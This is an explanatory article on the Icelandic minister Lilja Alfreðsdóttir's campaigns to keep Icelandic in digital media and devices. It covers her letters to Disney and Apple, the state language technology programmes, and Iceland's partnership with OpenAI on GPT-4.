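# Lilja Alfreðsdóttir on AI as threat and opportunity for small languages

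## Who is Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, and why did Icelandic need defending in the digital world?

Lilja Dögg Alfreðsdóttir is an Icelandic politician who argued, as a government minister between 2017 and 2024, that devices and media that work only in English endanger Icelandic. She later argued that artificial intelligence could help preserve languages with few speakers if the companies building it include them. Icelandic has roughly 350,000 speakers. For years before she took office, linguists had warned that Icelandic lacked the software it would need, and parliament had already asked for a plan.

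### Offices

Lilja (Icelanders go by their given names) has chaired the Progressive Party since February 2026. She was foreign minister from April 2016 to January 2017 and entered parliament in October 2016. Her work on language began in earnest on 30 November 2017, when she became minister of education, science and culture. The post put her in charge of schools, cultural policy and language technology, which is software that handles human language, such as speech recognition, translation, spell checking and chatbots. Her ministry signed the agreement that launched the government's language technology programme, and as education minister she wrote to Disney and Apple about the lack of Icelandic in their products.

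In November 2021 she became minister of culture and business affairs, also responsible for tourism, and held that office until 21 December 2024. A colleague took over schools, but she kept responsibility for language technology. In March 2024 a steering group recommended in the Government of Iceland's *Íslenskan okkar, alls staðar* (2024) ("Our Icelandic, everywhere") that her ministry start work on a national policy for language technology and AI, and study whether Iceland should have a public institute for both. (Lilja Dögg Jónsdóttir, who sat on the language technology steering group and chaired Iceland's AI policy committee, is a different person.) An action plan for Icelandic from Althingi, the parliament, also made the ministry responsible for preparing a fund for dubbing and subtitling. That work was scheduled for 2025–2026, after she left office. While she held this office, Miðeind,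 an Icelandic language technology company, worked with OpenAI on Icelandic.

### Pressure on a healthy language

Icelandic was doing well by the usual measures, which the linguist Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson reviewed in a 2018 talk, *Icelandic in social and digital upheaval*. It met the criteria for the top level on all six main factors of UNESCO's scale of language vitality. On another common scale, which grades how securely a language passes between generations, it was one level below the top. Until very recently, almost everyone in the country had spoken it as their first language.

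The small number of speakers mattered mainly because good software for a language is expensive however few people speak it. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues, 2020) describes the speakers of Icelandic as almost negligible in market terms and says that software makers therefore seldom support the language. Grammar adds to the expense. Icelandic words change their endings so much that one reference database needs 6.2 million forms to cover about 305,000 words, according to *Report on the Icelandic Language* (Rögnvaldsson, 2022). Developers need a correspondingly large amount of text to train a program that can handle these forms.

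Many Icelanders also tie the language to the existence of the nation. Ari Páll Kristinsson, head of language planning at the state's institute for Icelandic studies, said, "If we lost the Icelandic language, there would be no Icelandic nation," and added that without a nation there would be no sovereignty. The former president Vigdís Finnbogadóttir feared that Icelandic would end up "in the Latin bin". Both remarks appear in ArcticToday's 2017 press summary, *Digital devices snub Icelandic language*.

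Meanwhile, English was spreading through everyday life. Rögnvaldsson told his audience that tourist numbers had grown by about 30 per cent a year for some five years. Restaurants in central Reykjavík often had menus only in English, and customers complained that nobody on the staff understood Icelandic. Universities were teaching more and more of their courses in English.

Rögnvaldsson was more worried about children than about menus. Icelandic television dubs its programmes for young children and subtitles the rest, but most children and young people had moved to Netflix and YouTube, which offered very little in Icelandic. Computer games increasingly involved talking to players in other countries, usually in English. Children need enough Icelandic up to the age of six to nine to build a complete grammar of it, and Rögnvaldsson thought it possible, "theoretically at least", that a group of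 children or even a whole generation would get too little.

It was much less clear how far this had happened. A speech pathologist, Linda Björk Markúsardóttir, had written in the newspaper *Fréttablaðið* about children who recognised a thing in a picture but knew only the English word for it. Rögnvaldsson took such stories seriously but distrusted them as evidence. For every two Icelandic children who speak English together, he said, there may be two thousand who never do. He and Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir were leading a large study to find out. They drew a random sample of 5,000 people aged three and over from the national registry, and about 41 per cent of the adults and half of the children took part in the online survey. Almost 20 per cent of the three- to five-year-olds used a smartphone or computer for more than an hour a day, as did over 60 per cent of the eight- and nine-year-olds.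 These figures don't measure whether screen time harmed children's Icelandic. The closest evidence of an effect on the language came from a master's thesis by Elín Þórsdóttir, who found that 16- to 20-year-olds with more exposure to English also varied more in their use of the indicative and subjunctive. This is a correlation, and that part of the grammar had been shifting for a long time.

Icelandic had survived earlier threats, but Rögnvaldsson argued that the new contact with English was different in kind. The Danish linguist Rasmus Rask, who came to Iceland in 1813, predicted that nobody in Reykjavík would speak Icelandic a hundred years later. In the 1960s people feared the influence of the English-language television station at the American naval base in Keflavík, which for a few years was the only one in the country, but Icelandic survived that too. Rögnvaldsson said that there was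 now far more English than before, that it reached people at a much younger age, and that they used it in conversation instead of only hearing it.

He expected voice control to have the most far-reaching consequences. Phones, cars and household appliances were beginning to take spoken commands, but the assistants sold by Apple, Amazon and Google could not process Icelandic. Almost 70 per cent of the 13- to 15-year-olds in the survey could imagine giving such commands in English, while almost 80 per cent of those aged 60 or more could not. He argued that young people already know Icelandic is no use abroad and can live with that, but if they find they cannot use it at home either, they may come to think of it as old-fashioned and incomplete.

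### "Digital extinction"

The name for this danger came into the Icelandic debate through META-NET, a network of 60 research centres in 34 countries that the European Commission partly funded. More than 200 experts contributed to its study of 30 of Europe's roughly 80 languages. They graded the technology available for each language on a five-step scale, from "excellent" to "weak or non-existent", in four areas: automatic translation, speech, text analysis, and language resources (the collections of text and recordings that developers build on). *At Least 21 European Languages in Danger of Digital Extinction* (Rehm and Uszkoreit, 2012) reported that 21 languages had received the lowest grade in at least one area. Only English had "good" support, and no language had "excellent" support. Icelandic received the lowest grade in all four areas, along with Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese.

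The lowest grade was more telling in areas where few languages received it. *The Icelandic Language in the Digital Age*, which Rögnvaldsson, Jóhannsdóttir and colleagues wrote for the same series, lists 20 languages at the bottom for automatic translation, including Danish and Swedish, but only five for language resources. Rögnvaldsson later described Icelandic as having come second to last overall among the 30 languages.

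META-NET's experts graded software. They did not measure how many people used a language online or whether children were still learning it, so "extinction" was a forecast. Georg Rehm, one of the study's editors, said smaller languages were doomed to digital extinction unless someone equipped them with the basic technology. The Icelandic volume is less alarming than the announcement. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues wrote that Icelandic was "not in imminent danger", though they thought this could change dramatically once machines began to handle human language well.

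A year later, the mathematical linguist András Kornai gave the idea a harsher name in *Digital Language Death* (2013) and tested it differently, by asking whether people use a language to communicate online. He did not count archives and recordings, since scholars can maintain those for a language that nobody speaks. He collected data on more than 8,000 languages, including their traditional vitality rating, the size and quality of their Wikipedia, and whether they had a spell checker. He then trained statistical classifiers on clear examples of living and dead cases and used them to sort the rest. He concluded that fewer than 5 per cent of languages could still make the transition to digital use.

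Kornai's figure, often quoted beside META-NET's grades, does not make the outlook for Icelandic any worse. He did not single Icelandic out, and he thought that Faroese, with fewer than 50,000 speakers and a good Wikipedia, might have a better chance than many larger languages. META-NET had given Icelandic low grades for speech recognition and machine translation, but in Kornai's scheme these tools distinguish thriving languages from merely vital ones more than living languages from dead ones. He did consider such tools key to keeping a language from losing functions in the long run, a loss close to what Rögnvaldsson feared from voice control. Rögnvaldsson considered it an open question whether digital death leads to death in the real world.

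Newspapers made fewer of these distinctions. In April 2017 the Associated Press distributed *Icelandic language at risk; robots, computers can't grasp it* (2017), which by Rögnvaldsson's count appeared in at least 30 countries. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Icelandic language battles threat of 'digital extinction'" in February 2018, when Lilja had been minister of education for less than three months.

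### The policy she inherited

Iceland had tried to develop its language technology once before. In 1999 an expert group told the government that it would cost about one billion krónur, then around ten million euros, to develop the technology until the market could sustain it. The programme that followed, from 2000 to 2004, spent about an eighth of that, according to Rögnvaldsson and colleagues. It paid for some lasting groundwork, such as a database of inflections and a 25-million-word corpus (a large, organised collection of text or speech). Few companies entered the field afterwards, because they saw no profit in it.

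META-NET's grades reopened the matter. After discussing them, Parliament voted unanimously in May 2014 to have the minister of education appoint experts to draw up a plan and timetable for making Icelandic usable in digital technology. The experts reported in December 2014, and a small fund followed in 2015. In October 2016 the education minister at the time set up a steering group, which commissioned a detailed five-year plan from three specialists and received it in June 2017.

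While the plan was being written, the ministry gave the Associated Press its own estimate that an open-access database, which developers could use to add Icelandic to their products, would need about one billion krónur (8.8 million dollars) in seed funding. The finished plan cost about twice as much, around 18 million euros, and covered four kinds of software, a competitive research fund and a revived master's degree as well as data. The coalition that took office in November 2017, with Lilja as minister of education, promised to carry out the plan and put about a fifth of the money into the 2018 budget.

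The problem had been diagnosed and a plan designed before Lilja became minister, but it fell to her to carry out the plan. On 20 August 2018 her ministry signed an agreement with Almannarómur, a non-profit foundation, to run what became the Language Technology Programme for 2019–2023. After a European tender, Almannarómur chose a consortium of nine universities, institutions, associations and companies, which started work on 1 October 2019. The plan allowed five years, but the main programme finished early, at the end of 2022.

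Nikulásdóttir and colleagues set out its five core projects: language resources, speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spell and grammar checking. Much of the effort went into collecting language data. The Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, mostly news text, held 1.3 billion words when the programme began and had about doubled by the time Rögnvaldsson wrote *Language Report Icelandic* (2023). By May 2022, some 28,000 members of the public had recorded 2.85 million sentences, or more than 4,000 hours of speech, for a collection called Samrómur. Researchers also gathered texts with marked errors, including a set by dyslexic writers, to train spelling and grammar checkers. Miðeind built a system for translating between Icelandic and English, and an app called Embla became the first voice assistant to work in Icelandic.

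Rögnvaldsson judged that the programme had revolutionised the field, but that Icelandic still had fewer resources than most official European languages, with too little digital text, speech data and software. It had no adequate tools for summarising text or answering questions, and very little recorded conversation. A year earlier, he had warned that even the larger text collections were far too small for training AI models.

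The consortium released nearly everything free of charge, most of it under standard open licences that allow commercial use. The market was too small for any company to expect to earn back the cost of collecting Icelandic speech, but the state could pay for it once and let every company use the result. Iceland had also seen how little it could do with tools it did not control. Around 2011 Google had built a speech recogniser for Icelandic, and the Polish company Ivona, which Amazon later bought, had built a synthetic voice. Both were useful, but a decade later Rögnvaldsson described them as outdated and said that private ownership severely limited their use. Open licences also gave Icelandic ministers something to bring to negotiations. When the president of Iceland and Lilja, by then minister of culture, led a delegation to Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to ask them to include Icelandic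 in their products, they offered the companies everything the programme had made.

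## How did she describe the threat from English-language media and devices?

Lilja had begun writing to American companies the year before that delegation travelled. Much like Rögnvaldsson, she warned as education minister that Icelanders, especially children, were spending more and more time with screens and devices that offered them only English. In 2018 she relied on public money to address this, which she could spend without agreement from anyone abroad, but by 2021 she was asking Disney and Apple to change their products and could not force them to do so.

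### Books and voice technology, 2018

In September 2018 Lilja announced that the state would refund 25 per cent of the cost of publishing a book in Icelandic. Richard (2018), in *Icelandic language fighting tsunami of English*, reported for the news agency AFP that the purpose was to widen the choice of books in the language. The refund was for Icelandic authors and publishers and placed no requirements on foreign companies. AFP also reported that she had set aside 2.4 billion krónur for Icelandic voice recognition in assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. That is about the cost of the whole Language Technology Programme, so the money probably covered translation and spell checking too.

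"The technological changes are a real challenge," she told the agency that November. A schoolteacher in the same article, Sólveig Reynisdóttir, said more bluntly that her pupils sometimes lacked Icelandic words because they had never heard them. An 11-year-old pupil explained in Icelandic that he had to be able to read English "because it's everywhere".

Two language experts thought the alarm was overdone. Ari Páll Kristinsson, who had said in 2017 that without the language there would be no nation, now said, "We shouldn't be worried by a few red flags." Guðrún Kvaran, who headed the committee that coins new Icelandic words, pointed out that old Danish predictions that Icelandic would die out had already proved wrong. Icelanders were also publishing about 1,600 printed books a year, three times as many per person as the French.

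Judging by that last figure, the refund seems to have helped the part of Icelandic culture that needed it least. It could pay for more children's books, but it did nothing about YouTube and Netflix, which the 11-year-old and his classmates were watching.

### The letter to Disney, February 2021

Disney+ launched in Iceland in September 2020 with hundreds of films and thousands of television programmes, none of them in Icelandic. Distributors had already dubbed or subtitled many of the films in Icelandic for their original release. Hafstað (2020), in *Major Minus that Disney Plus Doesn’t Speak Icelandic*, named *Aladdin* and *The Lion King* among the films that children could not watch in Icelandic on the service. "The company has the ready material," said Bjarki Gunnarsson of the Icelandic distributor Myndform, who could not see what the problem was. The actor Jóhannes Haukur Jóhannesson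 made the same complaint on Twitter.

On 1 February 2021, Lilja wrote to Robert Chapek, then chief executive of the Walt Disney Company, to ask for Icelandic dubbing and subtitles. "Our language is the core of our nation's culture and identity," she wrote, according to IceNews' *Request made for Disney+ to include Icelandic language*. She said Icelanders worked hard to maintain the language among children and young people, who encountered other languages, mainly English, every day. She also argued that a thorough knowledge of a first language is vital to a child's development. She was sharper in public, calling it "unacceptable for a giant such as Disney" to leave existing Icelandic versions unused, according to What's On Disney Plus' *Iceland Education Minister Wants Shows & Movies On Disney+ Available In Icelandic*.

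Hans van Rijn, who ran the service in the Nordic and Baltic countries, gave the first answer within weeks. He wrote that Disney had been exploring how to add Icelandic since the launch and promised some dubbed and subtitled titles over the coming months, NordenBladet reported. Lilja replied on Facebook that she would push for this to happen quickly and check that it did, according to What's On Disney Plus' *Disney Responds To Iceland’s Minister’s Request For More Icelandic Subtitles & Dubbing*.

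In June 2021 Disney told her that it was preparing more than 600 titles with Icelandic subtitles or dubbing, including *Fantasia*, *Peter Pan* and *Pinocchio*. She wrote on Facebook that Iceland's voice had clearly been heard. Both the number and her reaction come from Nordic Labour Journal's 2022 article *Siri starts speaking Icelandic “in 12-18 months”*. The article also says she complained in her letter that Disney+ had only about 40 films dubbed in Icelandic, whereas reports from 2020 and early 2021 say it had none.

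The result was real and came quickly, though the letter may not have been the only cause. If van Rijn's account is right, Disney was already considering Icelandic before she wrote, and the public complaints had started months earlier. The figure of 600 also combines subtitles with dubbing. Lilja's argument was about children, and those too young to read cannot use subtitles, so the number of dubbed titles mattered more than the total.

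### The letter to Apple, 2021

Later that year Lilja wrote to Tim Cook, who was then Apple's chief executive. Nordic Labour Journal's *Small languages need big language’s help to reach IT giants* gives the argument in four steps:

1. Few countries can match Iceland for internet coverage or for the number of gadgets people own.
2. Those gadgets do not work in Icelandic.
3. Icelanders therefore worry about their language, which is central to how they see themselves as a nation and has stayed "nearly unchanged for a thousand years".
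4. Apple should help to maintain it by adding Icelandic to the voice, text and language features of its operating systems.

The first two steps of Lilja's argument were hard to dispute, but the third depends on the premise that people who talk to their devices in English will use less Icelandic or think less of it. Rögnvaldsson had argued as much about voice control, but in 2021 it was still a forecast. Lilja cited the language's thousand years of survival as a measure of what Iceland stood to lose, while Guðrún Kvaran had cited the same history as a reason not to worry.

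The fourth step is the weakest because the first three explain why Icelanders want the change but not why Apple should pay for it. The Disney letter has the same gap, but Disney mostly needed to release recordings that already existed.

### Whose phrase was "digital extinction"?

In the passages that reporters quoted from the two letters, Lilja wrote of worry, identity and maintaining the language. Those passages do not contain "digital extinction" or the related Icelandic phrase *stafrænn dauði* ("digital death"). The sources consulted do not record her using either phrase between 2017 and 2021, though she may have done so in Icelandic speeches or articles.

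Other people applied the idea to her cause, as *The Guardian* had in its 2018 headline. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* put *stafrænn dauði* in the headline of an essay by Egill Bjarnason, which Language Log's *Rescuing Icelandic* reproduces at length. Bjarnason writes that schoolchildren helped save Icelandic from "digital death" by reading 130,000 sentences aloud for the Samrómur collection. The extracts do not mention Lilja. The *Nordic Labour Journal* opened its article about the Apple letter with a warning that languages missing from the digital world will not survive. That warning came from a Nordic conference on language technology, and the letter as quoted is much milder.

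### Apple's response up to 2026

Apple did not follow Disney's example. After returning from the delegation's visit to Apple in May 2022, Lilja wrote on Facebook that they had heard there that few nations were ahead of Iceland in developing language technology, according to Iceland Monitor's *Exciting times ahead* (2022). The same year, the *Nordic Labour Journal* asked when Siri and Alexa would understand Icelandic. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who ran Almannarómur and was negotiating with the companies, answered, "I'm optimistic and I think it will happen in the next 12-18 months." Her forecast tends to be attributed to Lilja.

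The 18 months ended by the middle of 2024 at the latest. In April 2026 Logi Einarsson, by then culture minister, met Apple's representatives and again asked them to add Icelandic to the operating systems. Apple then received Icelandic language data to make the work easier, according to Mannlíf's *Ráðuneytið herðir þrýstinginn á Apple* ("The ministry steps up the pressure on Apple"). John Ternus succeeded Cook in September (Kjartansson, 2026, *Apple fær nýjan forstjóra*).

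On 16 November 2026, the Day of the Icelandic Language, Almannarómur and the promotion agency Íslandsstofa opened a petition to Apple, with the government's support. iPhones and Macs still had no Icelandic interface. Just over 3,000 people had signed by 20 November. Halldór Benjamín Þorbergsson, who chairs Almannarómur, wrote in an article that Apple was almost the only big technology company without Icelandic in its products. He complained that Icelanders still had to "kveikja á flashlight" ("switch on the flashlight"), using the English word for flashlight. DV's *Íslendingar beina spjótum sínum að Apple* (2026) ("Icelanders turn their spears on Apple") covers his article.

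More than five years have passed since Lilja's letter, and the delay itself may matter. Bjarnason warned in an essay that if Icelandic support arrives long after the technology, young people with good English might not switch to it. A child who was ten in 2021 is now about fifteen and has never had an iPhone with Icelandic menus.

### Can an appeal to culture answer the business case?

Rögnvaldsson shared Lilja's worry, but he also stated the main objection to her request, which is that supporting Icelandic costs a company as much as supporting French. An operating system has the same number of menus to translate in either language, and a speech recogniser needs many hours of recordings for each. French has around 300 million speakers, so the cost per speaker is more than 800 times higher for Icelandic. The journalist Ingibjörg Rósa Björnsdóttir had concluded in the *Reykjavík Grapevine*,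 in a piece excerpted in The Week's *Iceland*, that it isn't cost-effective for any company to build an interface in Icelandic.

Low revenue makes this worse, and the first step of the argument in Lilja's letter weakens her case. If Icelanders already own more gadgets than almost anyone, they are buying them in English, and Apple would win few new customers by adding Icelandic. The writer and translator Þórarinn Eldjárn suspected Disney of similar reasoning. He told the *New York Times* that either the company thought Iceland too small to bother with "or they assume everyone understands English." MultiLingual's *No Icelandic for Disney+* repeats the remark.

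An appeal to culture gives a company a reason to act without changing these sums, so it is most likely to succeed when acting is cheap. That fits Disney, which could use existing translations. Making new ones is expensive even for Icelandic firms. The members of FRÍSK, an association of film and television distributors, spend about 500 million krónur a year on translating, subtitling and dubbing, according to its 2024 submission to a government consultation, summarised on island.is. FRÍSK asked for a fund that its members and the streaming services could draw on, and did not appeal to culture.

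Even so, the small market has not kept every large company from supporting Icelandic. Google Translate included it by 2022, and Almannarómur announced an agreement with Microsoft that February. The Language Technology Programme had also taken over much of the cost by paying for the data. Jóhanna Vigdís said of her dealings with the companies, "We ask them what they need from us," which is a better reply to Rögnvaldsson's point than anything in the letter to Cook.

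Apple's history also suggests that translation costs are only part of the obstacle. Early Macintosh computers could run in Icelandic, and the Apple dealer in Iceland supplied the translations for many years. According to Halldór Benjamín, Apple closed its system to such additions in 2007. The remaining expense may be upkeep, since Apple would have to check every update in one more language, but this is a guess.

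Companies sometimes act for reasons other than sales. Iceland Monitor's *Icelandic needs a presence in the digital arena to survive* (2022) reported that President Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, who led the 2022 delegation with Lilja, said the companies' spokespeople were aware of their social responsibility. AppleInsider's *Endangered indigenous languages are being saved by the iPhone* (2026) reported that the iPhone supports more than 200 languages in some form, including indigenous ones. But a keyboard for a language is much cheaper than a translated system or a voice assistant, so that number is weak evidence that Apple would pay for what Lilja wanted.

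Greenlandic has at least as good a cultural claim to technology companies' support as Icelandic, but culture alone has not been enough. Beatrine Heilmann, who leads Greenland's language secretariat, told the *Nordic Labour Journal* that her office had tried for two years to get a spell checker into Microsoft Office. The big companies either ignored its letters or sent a standard reply. Lilja had the advantages of a minister's office, press attention and, by 2022, a large stock of free data.

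The closest comparison is Slovenia. In January 2023 Irena Joveva, a Slovenian member of the European Parliament, sent Cook an open letter much like Lilja's. *To the CEO of Apple enable the use of the Slovenian language* (2023) argues that Slovenian has stood the test of time although its nation is small, and that Europeans deserve content in their mother tongue however few people speak it. In April 2024 the Slovenian parliament required sellers of consumer electronics to provide operating systems in Slovenian. Apple added the language with iOS 18 that September, according to CE Report's *Apple devices can now "speak" Slovenian* (2024).

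Apple acted only after the law passed, as The Slovenia Times wrote, but the law may not have been the cause. The MEP Irena Joveva (2023) reported that two Apple representatives had already told her in March 2023 that the company was working harder on a Slovenian version, though they would not give a date. Her letter, commercial plans and the prospect of a law may all have contributed. Slovenian also has about six times as many speakers as Icelandic.

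By 2026 campaigners for small languages were relying less on culture. nra.lv's *Esam atstāti pabērna lomā* (2026) reported that all nine of Latvia's members of the European Parliament asked Apple that November to support Latvian, calling it a matter of security for the country's information space. In Iceland, Logi Einarsson called language technology a human right and collected accounts from disabled users. One mother of two could not answer an email from her child's after-school centre with her iPhone's built-in accessibility tools, because they do not support Icelandic. Others speak through a communication app with a specially made Icelandic voice, which they can lose for days or weeks if a system update breaks it. Both cases appear in Skessuhorn's *Skora á Apple að innleiða íslensku* (2026) ("Calling on Apple to introduce Icelandic"). They address the business case more directly than an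 appeal to a thousand years of literature does, since companies already build accessibility tools for a minority of their customers.

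## How did she come to present AI as an opportunity?

In May 2022 Lilja and President Guðni Th. Jóhannesson led a delegation to the United States to ask technology companies in person to support Icelandic. They mainly wanted to reach the makers of popular operating systems and apps, but their most successful meeting was in San Francisco with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had not yet released ChatGPT. OpenAI then chose Icelandic as the first language besides English for special training of its model GPT-4, according to the *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. Lilja's earliest known statement that AI could help Icelandic came when the government announced that work.

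### A request with something to offer

During the visit, it was the president who talked about AI. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the delegation discussed speech recognition and translation with Daniela Rus, who directed its computer science and AI laboratory. MIT News' *President Guðni Thorlacius Jóhannesson of Iceland visits MIT* quotes him as saying "AI plays a key role there" about giving Icelandic a place in the digital age. Lilja was in the delegation, but the article does not quote her. In the Facebook post that Iceland Monitor reported, she mentioned "new language technologies" but not AI. She wrote that she was optimistic about results and that the government brought "a lot to the table" by funding and investing in technology.

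Her letters to Disney and Apple, as far as reporters quoted them, offered no data, software or technical help. In 2022 the delegation could offer companies the Language Technology Programme's free data and software, and help building them into a product. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir of Almannarómur told the Nordic Labour Journal that Iceland had designed this material around the companies' needs and so had "a product to offer".

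Iceland had already paid to collect the data and offered it free, so it was asking much less of companies. A company that agreed still had to build Icelandic into its product, test it and maintain it.

In the spring of 2022, Microsoft released two synthetic Icelandic voices, Guðrún and Gunnar, and its first Icelandic speech recogniser. Jacky Kang, a team leader at Microsoft, later confirmed that the recogniser used open data from the Language Technology Programme. Almannarómur had announced its agreement with Microsoft in February, so these releases probably owed more to the data than to the visit. Google has not told the Icelanders whether it used their data.

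The material was also less ready to use than the offer implied. The steering group that wrote the 2024–2026 programme for Lilja's ministry found that Iceland still lacked solid test data, so companies could not easily judge the material's quality. The group had learned that most companies were open to Icelandic if it did not take too much effort or money, but wrote that there was "no way to ensure" that they would adopt it.

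### The GPT-4 statement of March 2023

The government announced the work with OpenAI on 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out. In the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic*, Lilja called it "a fantastic milestone for our language" and credited the Language Technology Programme. She said that the rapid development of AI was "very important for a language such as Icelandic" and that most of the possibilities were still unexplored. "We want the future to be able to speak to us in Icelandic," she said, adding that AI could help with that.

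She also said that Iceland gained "a distinct advantage through this cooperation", so the advantage came from working with OpenAI early rather than from AI itself. She did not say over whom, but she most likely meant other small languages. OpenAI ran six special projects for the launch, and Icelandic was the only national language among them. 40 volunteers had spent weeks helping to train the model to answer better in Icelandic. This advantage would shrink if OpenAI did the same for every language.

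In the statement, Lilja did not name any of the unexplored possibilities or mention children, who had been at the centre of her letter to Disney. She also did not discuss what it would mean for Icelandic to depend on one foreign company, or the mistakes the model still made in grammar and cultural knowledge, which OpenAI acknowledges in *Government of Iceland*.

Lilja's statement in the press release contains no explicit warning either. Her wish that the future should speak Icelandic may imply one, since the wish would be pointless if there were no risk of an English-only future. Guðni was more guarded in the same press release, saying that AI could help maintain the world's different languages "if it is implemented with care". The hope that Iceland's work would serve other languages also comes from him and from the government's own text. Lilja spoke only of Icelandic and "a language such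 as Icelandic".

OpenAI wrote that the partnership would "turn a defensive position into an opportunity to innovate". The phrase describes the change of tone well, but it comes from a company promoting its product. OpenAI credited the partnership to the president's initiative, while the government credited the visit by the president and ministers, so it is unclear how much of the partnership was Lilja's doing.

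### Defending Icelandic at home

Lilja kept pursuing the older measures after AI began to look useful. On 29 November 2023 the government presented an action plan for Icelandic that she had initiated as minister. It called for more dubbing and subtitling, better teaching of Icelandic, and job-related lessons for immigrants, which shows that she still thought the language needed protecting. Arctic Portal introduced the plan with its own warning about "digital minoritisation", in which a language loses ground to English online, and about a generation without a proper mother tongue.

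Earlier that month, on 9 November, she addressed the general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in Paris. In the text that the Government of Iceland (2023) published, she said countries must take seriously the impact of AI on their societies, "both positive and negative", and work together more closely. She also welcomed UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. These remarks are more cautious than the GPT-4 statement. She did not mention small languages, although UNESCO would have been an obvious place to argue for them. The speech was a general national statement that also had to cover the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the rights of Afghan women and the state of the UN's development goals.

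### Other languages in the Nordic countries

By then, Iceland's government had begun to consider languages other than its own. During its 2023 presidency of the Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, it set up a working group on languages that technology companies were likely to neglect. The group concentrated on minority languages and the languages of the West Nordic region (Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands), leaving out Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish. Only some of the languages it covered have official status.

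*Language Technology for Less-Resourced Languages in the Nordics* (Steingrímsson, Debess and colleagues, 2024) is the five experts' 48-page report on the state of the technology and the chances for collaboration. The government said it commissioned the report because languages with few native speakers are at greater risk of being overwhelmed by rapid technological change. A language is "less-resourced", however, if it has little text, speech data and software, regardless of how many people speak it. Icelandic has few speakers but, after years of public spending, a good deal of data. It could therefore serve as an example to its neighbours, though an unusually favourable one, since few languages of its size have a state that can spend as much on them.

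No known remarks by Lilja connect her personally with the group. It is evidence of what Iceland did while she was minister of culture.

### The programme for 2024–2026

In May 2023, Lilja appointed the steering group that planned the next stage of the Language Technology Programme. GPT-4 had come out two months earlier. It is a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The group consulted twelve representatives of companies, universities, ministries and other bodies, who disagreed about what such models meant for Icelandic. Some doubted that Iceland should keep building its own tools from scratch when adapting foreign ones could be cheaper and work better.

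The steering group chose to keep building but to commit to less in advance. It wrote that the importance of large language models had "far exceeded" what the first programme assumed, and that a new foreign system could make parts of Iceland's work obsolete overnight. The ministry and Almannarómur would therefore review the core projects every year.

The group also moved money towards getting people to use what already existed. The first programme had planned a fund to help companies put Icelandic into their products, but the fund never materialised. Almannarómur had only one employee working on the programme, and nobody was clearly responsible for promoting the results. The new plan proposed these yearly sums:

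| Purpose | Million krónur a year |
|---|---|
| Core projects | at least 100 |
| Grants for putting the technology to use | 60 |
| Maintenance | 40 |
| Running the programme, advice and promotion | at least 85 |

Companies would have to match the grants, and projects in health care and education would come first. The total is about 285 million krónur a year. The ministry's direct funding between 2018 and 2022 had averaged about 343 million, so the enthusiasm for AI did not come with a larger budget. A separate research fund was to continue unchanged.

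The steering group wanted to keep releasing everything free under open licences and to send more delegations abroad. After its success with OpenAI, it hoped to do the same with Google, which had just introduced its Gemini model. In November 2023 the University of Iceland and Miðeind also announced a major European Union grant to help build a large AI model for the Germanic languages, so Iceland was not relying only on American companies. Even after the work on GPT-4, the steering group considered the future of Icelandic in the digital world "still far from guaranteed".

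### "The Icelandic Approach"

The broadest version of the argument appeared in September 2024 in *The Icelandic Approach*, which Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote with Almannarómur and Miðeind. It does not quote Lilja, and no remarks by her at its launch have been found.

The ministry and its partners began by noting that companies train large language models mostly on text in English and a few other major languages, so the models work best in those languages. The models also pick up the cultural assumptions of the people who wrote the text. As more people use them, AI could pull the world "further towards a monoculture". Speakers of well-represented languages would benefit while others fell behind, which the paper calls an "AI divide". Jóhanna Vigdís had already used that phrase in OpenAI's account of the partnership.

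To prevent this, the ministry proposed an international project with AI companies, researchers, governments, language communities and bodies such as UNESCO. It would produce some or all of five things:

1. Guidelines for finding and licensing training data, with attention to copyright.
2. A shared, open store of text and example instructions in many smaller languages, with advice on collecting and filtering them.
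3. Regularly updated benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and a public ranking of how well models know these languages and cultures.
4. Benchmarks for bias and offensive output.
5. Research grants and cooperation with universities.

The requests to AI companies are more specific than anything in the letters of 2021. The ministry wanted developers to say how much data, and what kind, a language community must supply to make a real difference. It asked them to document their methods for filtering text and to check that safety restrictions, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, also work in smaller languages. It also wanted companies to routinely report how their models perform in these languages.

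It proposed a single score for that purpose, based on both a model's average across languages and the variation between them. If one model scored 95 in English and 45 in Icelandic, and another scored 70 in both, their averages would be the same but the second would rank higher. A company that wanted a good score could no longer make up for poor Icelandic with excellent English.

Another request concerned tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Developers usually fix a model's list of tokens before training, and English words get a large share of it, so the same sentence breaks into more tokens in a smaller language. The ministry explained that computation typically grows with the square of the number of tokens, so twice as many tokens would need about four times as much. (In practice only part of the computation grows that fast, so the increase is usually smaller.) According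 to the ministry, Miðeind's exchanges with OpenAI helped improve support for many languages in later models, especially GPT-4o, which had a larger and more multilingual token list.

In 2021 Lilja had asked Disney for Icelandic soundtracks because children were surrounded by English. Her ministry now also suggested that AI could subtitle videos and games automatically and eventually translate the voices as people watched or played. If that worked well, children could watch programmes in Icelandic without a minister having to persuade each company to pay for dubbing.

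The ministry also feared that a firm working in Icelandic would be at a disadvantage against competitors who "cop out" by using only English. It compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, since each firm may save money by switching to English whatever the others do, even if they would all prefer a country where business is done in Icelandic. Good Icelandic AI would make the switch less tempting.

Some of Iceland's methods would be fairly easy to copy. Its writers' union, for instance, agreed to let authors contribute book manuscripts if the programme cut them into pieces of about 500 words and shuffled the pieces. The programme would also remove authors' names by default. These steps were meant to stop a model from reproducing a book or imitating a named writer. Iceland's money and decades of linguistic groundwork are harder to copy. The ministry conceded that it "remains to be seen" whether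 leading models can adequately support every language, and advised communities to start by realistically assessing their linguistic, human and financial resources. It argued that even a small corpus was worth collecting, both to preserve the language and because later methods might need less data.

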